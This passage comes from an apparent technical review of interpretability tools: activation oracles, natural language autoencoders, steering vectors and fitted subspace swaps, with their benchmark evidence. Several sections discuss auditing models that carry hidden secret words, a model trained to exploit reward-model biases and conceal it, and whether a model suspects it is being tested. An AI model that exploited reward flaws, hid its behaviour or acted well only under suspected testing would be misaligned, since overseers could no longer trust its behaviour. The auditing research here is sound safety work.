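The researchers fitted probes to the oracles' activations, recorded while the oracles answered questions about hints. Near the last layer, the probes picked the right word out of five about 93% of the time for the own oracles, almost the same as for the base oracle. But when they applied the "leaf" oracle's output layer to those activations, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among about 152,000 tokens, compared with 3 for the base oracle.

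The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes inside the oracles were fitted and tested on examples from the same ten fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by recognising each model from other traces of its fine-tuning, without detecting anything that means "leaf". Bersia and Gaintseva give this warning about similar probes on the fine-tuned models themselves. Those probes were over 98% accurate even when the models were answering unrelated questions.

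Removing part of the oracle's training gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off the extra weights in layers 18–23 of each own oracle, the probability of the secret word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Removing weights can't add information, so the training of those layers must have been suppressing something the oracle could otherwise have reported. The researchers only tested each oracle's own word, so the same layers might suppress other words too.

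The problem is hard to detect from the oracle's confidence. On hints about "leaf", the "leaf" oracle assigned an average probability of 0.86 to its top answer but only 0.28 to "leaf", compared with 0.80 and 0.63 for the base oracle. So if an auditor asks an oracle about a concept and gets a confident answer that doesn't mention it, the concept may still be present.

### Why exposure made the word harder to report

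Bersia and Gaintseva did not test what caused the blind spot, but the training set-up suggests an explanation. Suppose every activation from the "leaf" model has the form

*h* = *x* + *d*,

where *x* depends on the text and *d* is a trace of the secret word that is there whatever the text is about. The training questions ask about tone, sentiment or nearby words, so the right answers depend only on *x*. If *d* makes the oracle more likely to answer "leaf", it increases the loss, and training will teach the oracle to cancel it. An oracle trained on the "moon" model learns to cancel a different direction and can still read "leaf". If *d* also includes a part that all the game-playing models share, cancelling that part would explain why the cross oracles got worse too.

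Some of the paper's measurements fit this explanation. The researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning made to activations on unrelated prompts, then ranked all tokens by how strongly this change promoted them. For the cooperative model trained only on the game, "moon" ranked 352nd. For the one also trained on chat, it ranked about 20,800th, so most of the trace was gone, and the blind spot was much smaller. The results for "book" don't fit, because it ranked about 47,000th even without the chat data, yet its own oracle was 33 points worse on hints than the cross oracles. Either this measurement misses some of the trace or the explanation is incomplete.

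The result is a problem for the idea that more coverage always helps. "Leaf" left a trace in the activations the own oracle trained on, but it was hardly ever the right answer to a question about them. A count of the concepts present in those activations would include "leaf", although it is the word this oracle reads worst. A better count would include only concepts that vary between examples and affect the right answers. This way of counting is also consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' results, since their extra data added new kinds of questions.

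These results favour using an oracle trained on the original model to audit a narrowly fine-tuned one. Training one oracle on many fine-tuned models, with questions about their secret words, might also remove the blind spot. This could be checked by testing the oracle on a word left out of that training.

### Autoencoders on models they did not train on

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their autoencoders seemed to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they had not studied this carefully. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested it on four open models with published autoencoders. They fine-tuned three copies of each model to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), then used the published verbalizers, without further training, to describe the activations at every token.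 The descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of tokens, depending on the model.

The verbalizer could not have copied the word from the text, because the prompts were identical for the three copies of each model and contained none of the three words. On these prompts, the descriptions contained the right word at 12–25% of tokens and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. This is good evidence that the verbalizers read the activations. The test was new in that the model's activations contained the word when the text did not, but the concept was not quite held out, because a verbalizer will have been exposed to "moon" many times in ordinary text.

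Torrielli and colleagues did not train any autoencoders on the fine-tuned copies, so we don't know whether such autoencoders would develop the same blind spot as the oracles. They might, because a reconstructor can learn to add a constant trace to every activation it rebuilds, even if the description doesn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and it found the hidden concept. The model was first trained on made-up documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

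With the autoencoder, the auditor sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help. That text contained none of the made-up documents, but the concept was not fully held out, because the verbalizer had started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and its weights already held some knowledge of those documents. The layer also mattered, since autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that these were biases of reward models.

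### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a text about Korean historical records, the description included a real source that does not appear in the text. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than other claims. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

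*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this results from the training objective. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is correct.

They prefer tests that could prove an explanation wrong. In an earlier study of Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had not been using the Texas feature to reach its answer, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

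Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The experiment used the reconstructor *R* of a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to score each candidate description *c* of an activation *h* by the cosine similarity between *R*(*c*) and *h*. The verbalizer's description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote the description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

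This result fits the argument, but it is imprecise. It comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50% or above 70%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If a claim was already false before it was changed, neither version was correct, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the training objective rewards truth to some extent, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

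False details matter less if an auditor only needs the theme, but themes can be ambiguous too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these mentions, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. The experiments show that the descriptions track something related to tests, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

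### The case for verbalizers, and their limits

The main argument for natural language autoencoders is that an auditor doesn't have to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that when Claude answered an English message in Russian, nobody would have thought to ask whether it took the user for a Russian speaker. They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer to a question, because an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. In some oracles they trained themselves, rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%.

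Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers and are not trained to express uncertainty. They also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting a model's made-up answers, a task for which an oracle might have seemed useful. They see convenience as the advantage of oracles, since one trained oracle can answer many kinds of questions without new setup for each task. Neither kind of verbalizer shows which part of the activation led to its output, and either could make inferences beyond what the activation contains.

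Autoencoders are also slow. The ones for Claude generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors can often skip most tokens. They chose 5% of tokens using only the structure of the chat, such as where a message ends. On three of their four datasets, describing only those tokens was nearly as likely to produce a relevant description as describing every token.

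### Reading activations or just reading the transcript

Researchers know the right answer for a planted concept such as a secret word, but they usually don't know the true cause of behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps predict what a model will do when its prompt changes. Its method, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to real prompts and has an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

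In one example, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because some parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the investigator can check this by running the edited prompt.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers' summary, reports that none of these tools improved its predictions. This held for two studied models, three families of predictor and a range of settings, including attempts to get the predictor to use the tools better.

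The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs were irrelevant or misleading, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript. The predictor needed the causal link between the two, which the outputs almost never described.

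This result counts against the tools more than a failure on an artificial task would, because the behaviours came from ordinary conversations and the tools had helped in earlier tests with planted secrets. But the test favours reading the transcript, since each possible cause was something in the prompt that an investigator could edit. One of the researchers had thought the tools could plausibly help here and thought less of the tools after the result. They still expect verbalizers to be most useful where such experiments are difficult. For example, a model might behave well only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which it could do serious harm.

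Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools to assess its models before release. They still consider the tools valuable, but treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They recommend that future investigations separate what a tool revealed from what was already visible in the transcript. Most of Anthropic's published case studies don't do this, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

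CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then tested the models on questions that contained a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Both models became much better at predicting whether removing the hint would change their answer, although their training included no such hints. They made these predictions from the transcript, without a tool for reading activations.

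## Steering vectors: one concept at a time

Probes and verbalizers read a model's internal state. A steering vector changes that state and, like a probe, represents a single concept. The useful tests of a vector for French are therefore whether it still makes the model respond in French to new requests and whether it leaves other concepts unchanged.

### From examples to a vector

One widely used recipe is contrastive activation addition. Researchers take *N* questions, each with one answer that shows a trait and one that doesn't. They run the model on both versions, record the activation at the answer and average the differences:

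*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁻)]

This is difference-in-means for paired examples. To steer, they add the vector at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The effect depends on how the later layers respond. Let *m*(*h*) measure how strongly the model favours the trait, for example its raw score for the trait's answer minus its raw score for the other answer. For small α,

*m*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *m*(*h*) + α(*g* · *v*),

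where *g* is the gradient of *m*: how much *m* rises per unit increase in each number of the activation. The vector is the same for every input, but *g* varies with the text. If *g* · *v* is positive for one request and negative for another, the same vector works on the first and backfires on the second. Other concepts have gradients too, and the vector will shift any concept whose gradient is not perpendicular to it. Increasing α strengthens the wanted and unwanted effects together.

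### What AxBench measures

Wu and colleagues used SAE labels from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, as concepts in AxBench. For each of 500 labels, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include the concept, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary responses. Each method fits its vector to these 144 examples.

The test uses ten general requests per concept, with 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues choose the best strength on five of the requests and report the score on the other five. The overall score is the harmonic mean that Sun and colleagues also used, with *C*, *I* and *F* standing for the grades for concept, relevance to the request and fluency:

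3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A fluent response full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge but only loosely related to the request might get 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. If it ignored the request altogether, it would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects its concept in text, and a method's detection and steering results can differ greatly. The table shows averages over two models and two layers of each. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, fits one direction for both detection and steering.

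| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe detects concepts as well as any of these methods but hardly steers the model. Fitting a probe only requires finding a direction that separates the examples, and that direction may have little effect on later layers. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a direction will steer the model, even for the concept it was fitted to.

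The steering scores for ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and the probe are held-in scores. These methods don't take a concept as input, so a 501st concept would need new examples and a new vector. The average over 500 concepts still indicates how well each method would work on another concept from a similar list, once someone has collected the examples.

The forecast depends on the list of concepts, however. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAE labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote their own concepts at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. For example, the broad target is to express autonomy, the narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". They used 70 training examples per concept and graded outputs from 0 to 4 on the same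 three qualities.

On personality concepts in Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means had harmonic means of 3.10, 3.10 and 0.05 from the broadest level to the narrowest, so a vector can fail almost completely on the concept it was meant for. Prompting with three examples scored 3.10, 3.27 and 3.47. RePS, which trains its vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored 2.12 at the narrowest level, so averaging the activations is at least part of the reason for the failure.

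### The same concept on new inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of reliability, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's persona. It used two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The researchers steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the trait's answer at each strength. They called the slope "steerability", which corresponds to *g* · *v* in the approximation above.

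Steerability varied widely between questions about the same trait. On several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, which an average over the dataset would not show.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the trait's answer was labelled "B", and on others when it was labelled "A". The choice between "Yes" and "No" also mattered. Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training data, so a simple imbalance there was not the cause.

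They also tested new settings by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. To allow for settings that are hard to steer in, they divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector fitted in the new setting:

relative steerability = *s*(*v*_old, new setting) / *s*(*v*_new, new setting)

Most vectors carried over reasonably well to the new settings, but their effects were weaker on average, particularly for Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

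### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for predictors of unreliability in the training activations of 36 datasets, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences *h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁻) pointed in similar directions. They were also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector.

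Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven formats, which produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a related workshop paper, reports that vectors from all seven formats it tested had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. A trait may therefore have many usable directions. The formula allows this because any two vectors with the same *g* · *v* have the same approximate effect.

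Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it remained 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

To investigate why, they built synthetic activations with a known concept direction and random noise from other features. The SNR closely tracked how well *v* matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Sampling error would produce this pattern. If *S* is the true ratio and there are *n* independent examples of each class, the squared cosine between *v* and the true difference is roughly

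*nS* / (1 + *nS*).

With *S* = 0.02, 72 examples per class give a cosine of about 0.77, and 500 give about 0.95. Collecting more examples should therefore help when a concept's signal is weak.

However, adding examples doesn't remove a cue that always accompanies the concept, such as the role-play instructions in some deception data. Such a cue makes *v* longer and can raise the SNR while turning *v* away from the concept. The synthetic test couldn't reveal this problem because its noise was unrelated to the labels. A low SNR is a useful warning about a newly fitted vector, but a high one doesn't establish that the vector represents the intended concept.

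### New languages and growing side effects

SteerScope, a test suite, covers far more methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, using AxBench's concepts and two Gemma-2 models. The methods include prompting and fine-tuning for comparison.

To test generalization, they gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as well as English. For each language, they calculated the gain in the overall score relative to the unsteered model. Retention is the average gain in the four other languages divided by the gain in English.

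The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with English first and the average of the other languages second. Gains and losses are on the 0–2 grading scale. A-PSR learns a direction for each concept and adjusts its strength at every token. HyperSteer and FLAS are the two editors that accept descriptions.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
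| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

For most methods, the concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the side effects, which measuring only the concept would have missed, were larger. Relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison, and fluency fell more for 9. Difference-in-means kept nearly all of its effect on the concept but lost more than half of its overall gain because the responses became less fluent and less relevant.

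This test changes the language of the requests but keeps the concepts the same, so "generalization" here means transfer to a new setting. A tool that does well on new concepts can still do badly in a new setting. FLAS scored almost the same on held-in and held-out concepts in its developers' tests, but it lost more than half of its concept gain here when the language changed.

Yang and colleagues also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The side effects generally grew with the strength of steering, as the formula suggests. Some weak interventions improved other abilities slightly, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. This suggests that the vectors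 shift other concepts in particular directions and don't just damage the model generally.

The suite also measured how many examples each method needs to learn a concept, which matters when adding a new one. Difference-in-means reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more. But the full effect of difference-in-means is small, so the method is often not worth using.

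### Effects on concepts nobody aimed at

A measure such as fluency can't show which other concepts a vector has changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested for such changes using sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated the sentences from a grammar, so they could label every property exactly and control how often any two occurred together.

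Researchers trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one property, so they looked well separated. The researchers then chose a feature for each value, such as "positive sentiment" or "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum strength, which amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. They used probes on the final layer to measure what changed.

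They defined the selectivity of a feature as

(size of change in the target value) / (sum of the sizes of changes in values of the other properties),

measuring changes in log-probability. The denominator leaves out other values of the same property, because a rise in positive sentiment should lower negative sentiment.

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data. If there are eight unrelated values, for example, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each one changes half as much as the target on average. Some individual features did much better, and the best reached 2.74. Steering increased the intended value but usually changed several others too.

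Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The sum of the separate effects explained at least 93% of the variance in the combined effect. This shows that the features don't interact, but they may still not be independent, since each could change both properties. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 units and past tense by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 0.5 and past tense by 2. Together they raise positive sentiment by 2.5 and past tense by 3, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

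Steering with one feature's vector can change tense even if that vector is perpendicular to the tense vector. It leaves tense unchanged only if it is perpendicular to the gradient for tense, so a cosine near zero between the two vectors does not rule out side effects.

The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary use. The sentences were simple, the models were small, and five times the maximum is a strong intervention that may put activations outside the range where the probes are reliable. But the experiment shows that a feature can pass the usual tests of separation and still have unwanted effects. Testing for those effects requires a list of concepts that the vector should not change, and the test can only find changes in those concepts.

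### New members of a familiar category

Some steering vectors and related tools produce things that were absent from their training examples. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this with concepts that have many members, such as animals, plants, vehicles and countries. The animals come from six groups, including mammals, birds and fish, with five animals in each.

The researchers fit each representation to only some of the animals. Half of the splits leave out a whole group, such as all the birds, and the other half leave out individual animals from several groups. For each animal included, they train on the model's activations just before it would name the animal, for example at the end of a sentence that describes a lion and stops at "is called a".

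Many of the methods represent the concept as a region. They start at the average activation *b* and move by random amounts *z* along a few fitted directions, the columns of *L*:

*s* = *b* + *Lz*

Steering then moves the model's activation towards the sampled point:

*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α*s*

Different samples can lead to different animals, whereas when Appapogu and colleagues added a single vector in the usual way, the model often named the same few. Their score therefore includes a fourth grade for the diversity of the members named. On Gemma-3-1B, a version of difference-in-means with several directions scored 1.59 out of 2, compared with 1.04 for a single direction. Prompting scored 0.98 on this small model but was the best method on the three larger ones.

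Many methods produced animals that were not in the training data. On Gemma-3-1B, difference-in-means with several directions produced an average of 72 unseen animals and 36 unseen countries per split, compared with 41 and 11 for difference-in-means with a single direction. On Gemma-3-27B, the single direction produced more unseen animals than several directions did, 43 compared with 35.

These counts are hard to interpret because there is no total number of animals named to compare them with. The definition of "unseen" also varies between absent from the training split, which would include withheld birds, and absent from the whole dataset, which would exclude them. So the counts don't show how often a method recovered a group the researchers deliberately left out.

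A clearer comparison comes from a method that fits a curve through the average activations for the days of the week. Leaving some days out of the fit lowered its score only slightly, from 1.93 to 1.84 on Gemma-3-27B, from 1.71 to 1.69 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.73 to 1.64 on Qwen-3.5-4B. These are overall scores, so they don't show how well the method did on the missing days alone.

The model already has information about herons, so the fitted region doesn't have to contain anything specific to them. It may only need to put the model in a state where it is about to name an animal. One control supports this for Gemma-3-1B. Sampling in random directions around the average activation scored 1.39, not far below the 1.59 scored with the fitted directions. On the other three models, the same control scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the fitted directions mattered much more there.

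This is generalization to new members of a held-in concept. Someone who labelled the training sentences by asking "is this an animal?" could label a heron by asking the same question, even if the training data contained no birds. Leaving out all the birds is a harder test than leaving out one, but the concept being tested is still "animals".

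## Fitted subspace edits: what a held-out test removes and what it leaves

A steering vector adds the same direction to every activation. Another kind of edit copies part of the model's activation on one input into its run on another. Researchers use these swaps to find out where a model stores a piece of information, and they often use training to choose which part to copy.

### Swapping part of an activation

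To find which part of an activation carries a city's continent, we can run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" (the source) and "Paris is in the continent of" (the base), then copy part of the source activation into the base run. If the model completes the base prompt with "Asia", the copied part seems to carry the continent. As in the causal editing test for SAEs, the same swap should not change other facts, so the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

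Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark of such tests. Its Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and its Isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which part to copy. Let *h*_b and *h*_s be the base and source activations, and let the columns of *P* be *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. The edited activation is

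*h*′ = *h*_b + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b).

Multiplying by *PP*ᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the *k*-dimensional subspace. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts *P* to minimise the average of

−log *p*(*y** | *h*′),

where *y** is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, here "Asia". The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce *y**. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

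Like a steering vector, a DAS subspace is fitted to one concept. RAVEL therefore tests the subspace on new inputs (held-out cities) or in a new setting (held-out prompt wordings), and uses the other attributes to check for side effects. In their original experiments, Geiger and colleagues measured the main accuracies on the same data they used to fit the subspaces.

A flexible search can succeed by accident. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

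A held-out test can show that a fitted subspace doesn't work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted subspaces to find the carried digit in arithmetic problems, using 1,024 training pairs for each of two versions of a model. The subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swaps within them succeeded on only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 new pairs for the two versions.

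### When a part does more than the whole

A subspace can also pass a held-out test with a score that seems too high. Swapping a learned subspace often changes the output more than copying the entire activation (whole-state patching) does, even though the entire activation includes that subspace. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigated this using whole-state patching as their reference. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

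Let Δ = *h*_s − *h*_b, and let *g* again be the gradient of the model's preference, here for "Asia" over "Europe". Swapping along a single direction *d* of length 1 has an effect of roughly

(*g* · *d*)(*d* · Δ).

Summing this over a full set of perpendicular directions gives *g* · Δ, the approximate effect of copying everything. Copying only some directions can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the remaining directions move the output in the opposite direction.

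Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and *g* has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular direction accounts for the remaining −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the full copy because it also moves the activation 0.354 along the second coordinate, which affects the output but doesn't differ between the two inputs.

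Training finds such directions because the loss keeps falling as "Asia" becomes more likely, even after the swap has matched the effect of whole-state patching. If *g* points the same way for every pair and makes an angle θ with the average change in the activation, the best single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of copying everything. The median angle was 79.7° in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

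To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz fitted single directions on 90 tasks across 14 models. They first edited the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect, *T*, as replacing the whole input. The effect of DAS with its usual loss was significantly above *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect for each model ranged from 1.64*T* to 3.00*T*.

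They then changed only the loss, so that it penalised the squared distance from *T*. From the same starting directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from *T*. This is strong evidence that most of the excess came from the training objective.

DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations inside six smaller models. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at each location again removed most of the excess.

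On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that the gap was almost entirely excess, so it isn't evidence that DAS located the concept better. Accuracy can hide this excess, because two swaps that both produce "Asia" every time get the same score however far each pushes the output.

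A direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching and still be right. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described "illusory" directions that work by activating a pathway the model normally leaves dormant. But a direction they validated as faithful to the model also had a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% versus 123.6% on their measure). Other researchers argue that even the disputed effects can reveal real structure. The comparison with whole-state patching measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, not whether the direction represents the concept.

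### What new examples remove

One might expect new examples to get rid of the excess, since it comes from training. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why they usually don't by splitting the effect of direction *d* on example *i* into two parts:

*e*ᵢ(*d*) = *s*(*d*) + *r*ᵢ(*d*).

Here *s*(*d*) is the average effect over all examples of this kind, and *r*ᵢ(*d*) is example *i*'s deviation from that average. Training can choose a direction for which *r* happens to be large on the fitted examples. On new examples from the same distribution, *r* averages zero, so the expected score is *s*(*d*). But *s*(*d*) still includes any excess that all the examples share.

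Suppose whole-state patching raises the preference for the new answer by 4 units, while a fitted direction raises it by 10 units on the cities used in fitting and by 9 on new cities. Testing on new cities removes 1 unit of overfitting, but the remaining effect is still 5 units larger than the effect of whole-state patching.

The experiments fit this account. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "John gave a phone to" with the right name. On new sentence templates for the two-name version of this task, DAS still exceeded *T* in all 13 cases. On RAVEL's held-out prompts, it exceeded *T* in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could.

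Tanyel and Ayvaz ran two harder tests that changed the kind of text. For grammatical tasks, they used a separate test set of different sentences. For sentiment, they trained on a template for movie reviews and tested on other templates. In both cases, they used the training pairs to search for the single direction with the largest effect, then measured its effect on the new text.

| Test on a different kind of text | Grammar | Sentiment |
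|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 | 121 |
| Largest-effect direction still above *T* | 97 | 60 |
| DAS also above *T* in those cases | 90 | 54 |
| Median effect of DAS over all cases | 0.45*T* | 0.83*T* |

The largest-effect direction therefore stayed above *T* in about half of the cases, and DAS usually did too. The harder tests removed more of the excess than new examples did, but they left many directions with less effect than replacing the input. Falling below *T* doesn't establish that the remaining effect is the network's own, since a direction can transfer badly and still push the output in ways that whole-state patching does not.

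Even these tests changed only the setting and kept the concept the same.

### Editors that stop helping on new scenes

Fitted edits can also lose their benefit on new examples. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on visual world models, which predict the next frames of a game or simulation from earlier frames and actions. Each prediction feeds into the next, so the researchers edited one prediction and measured whether the following eight improved.

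They tested ten editors on three models and three tasks: the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun and a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. The editors included difference-in-means, probes used in reverse, small neural networks and a version of DAS. In 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the gain averaged over those eight predictions was lower on unseen episodes or levels than in validation. In 25, the editor helped in validation but did harm in the test.

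These counts overstate the failures. Of the 25 reversals, 21 were losses of less than a quarter of a percentage point on the test, and only four had a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. Yao and colleagues also chose each editor's settings to maximise its validation score on only five to eight episodes or levels, so some decline was likely even if the editors transferred perfectly.

To investigate the failures, the researchers compared each fitted edit with two others of equal length:

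- a random edit, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect
- a reference edit, which moves the activation towards the one the model computes from the real frame

Three representative editors helped in validation but did harm on the held-out test. Random edits had little effect and the reference edits still helped, so an edit of that size could have improved the predictions, but the fitted direction was wrong. One of the clearest reversals in the full results came from an editor that follows paths between known activations. On the pole task in the model DIAMOND, it gained 3.83 points in validation but lost 2.94 on the test, while random edits of equal length changed almost nothing.

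Comparison with the reference edit can also show that a fitted edit fails mainly because it is too small. Another editor barely helped DIAMOND in Crafter, and the reference edit barely helped either when the researchers shortened it to the fitted edit's length. At full length, the reference edit gained 10.76 points.

Fitted editors beat the full reference edit in only one of the nine combinations of model and task, the pole task in DreamerV3. There, the best of the ten editors gained 3.22 points on new episodes, compared with 0.92 for the full reference edit, 1.18 for the reference edit at matched length and 0.24 for a random edit. DAS similarly exceeded whole-state patching. Yao and colleagues scored the predictions against real frames, so the extra gain is useful to someone who wants better predictions. It would be weaker evidence about what the model normally computes, because training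 rewarded the editor for improving the image by any means.

### Choosing a control edit

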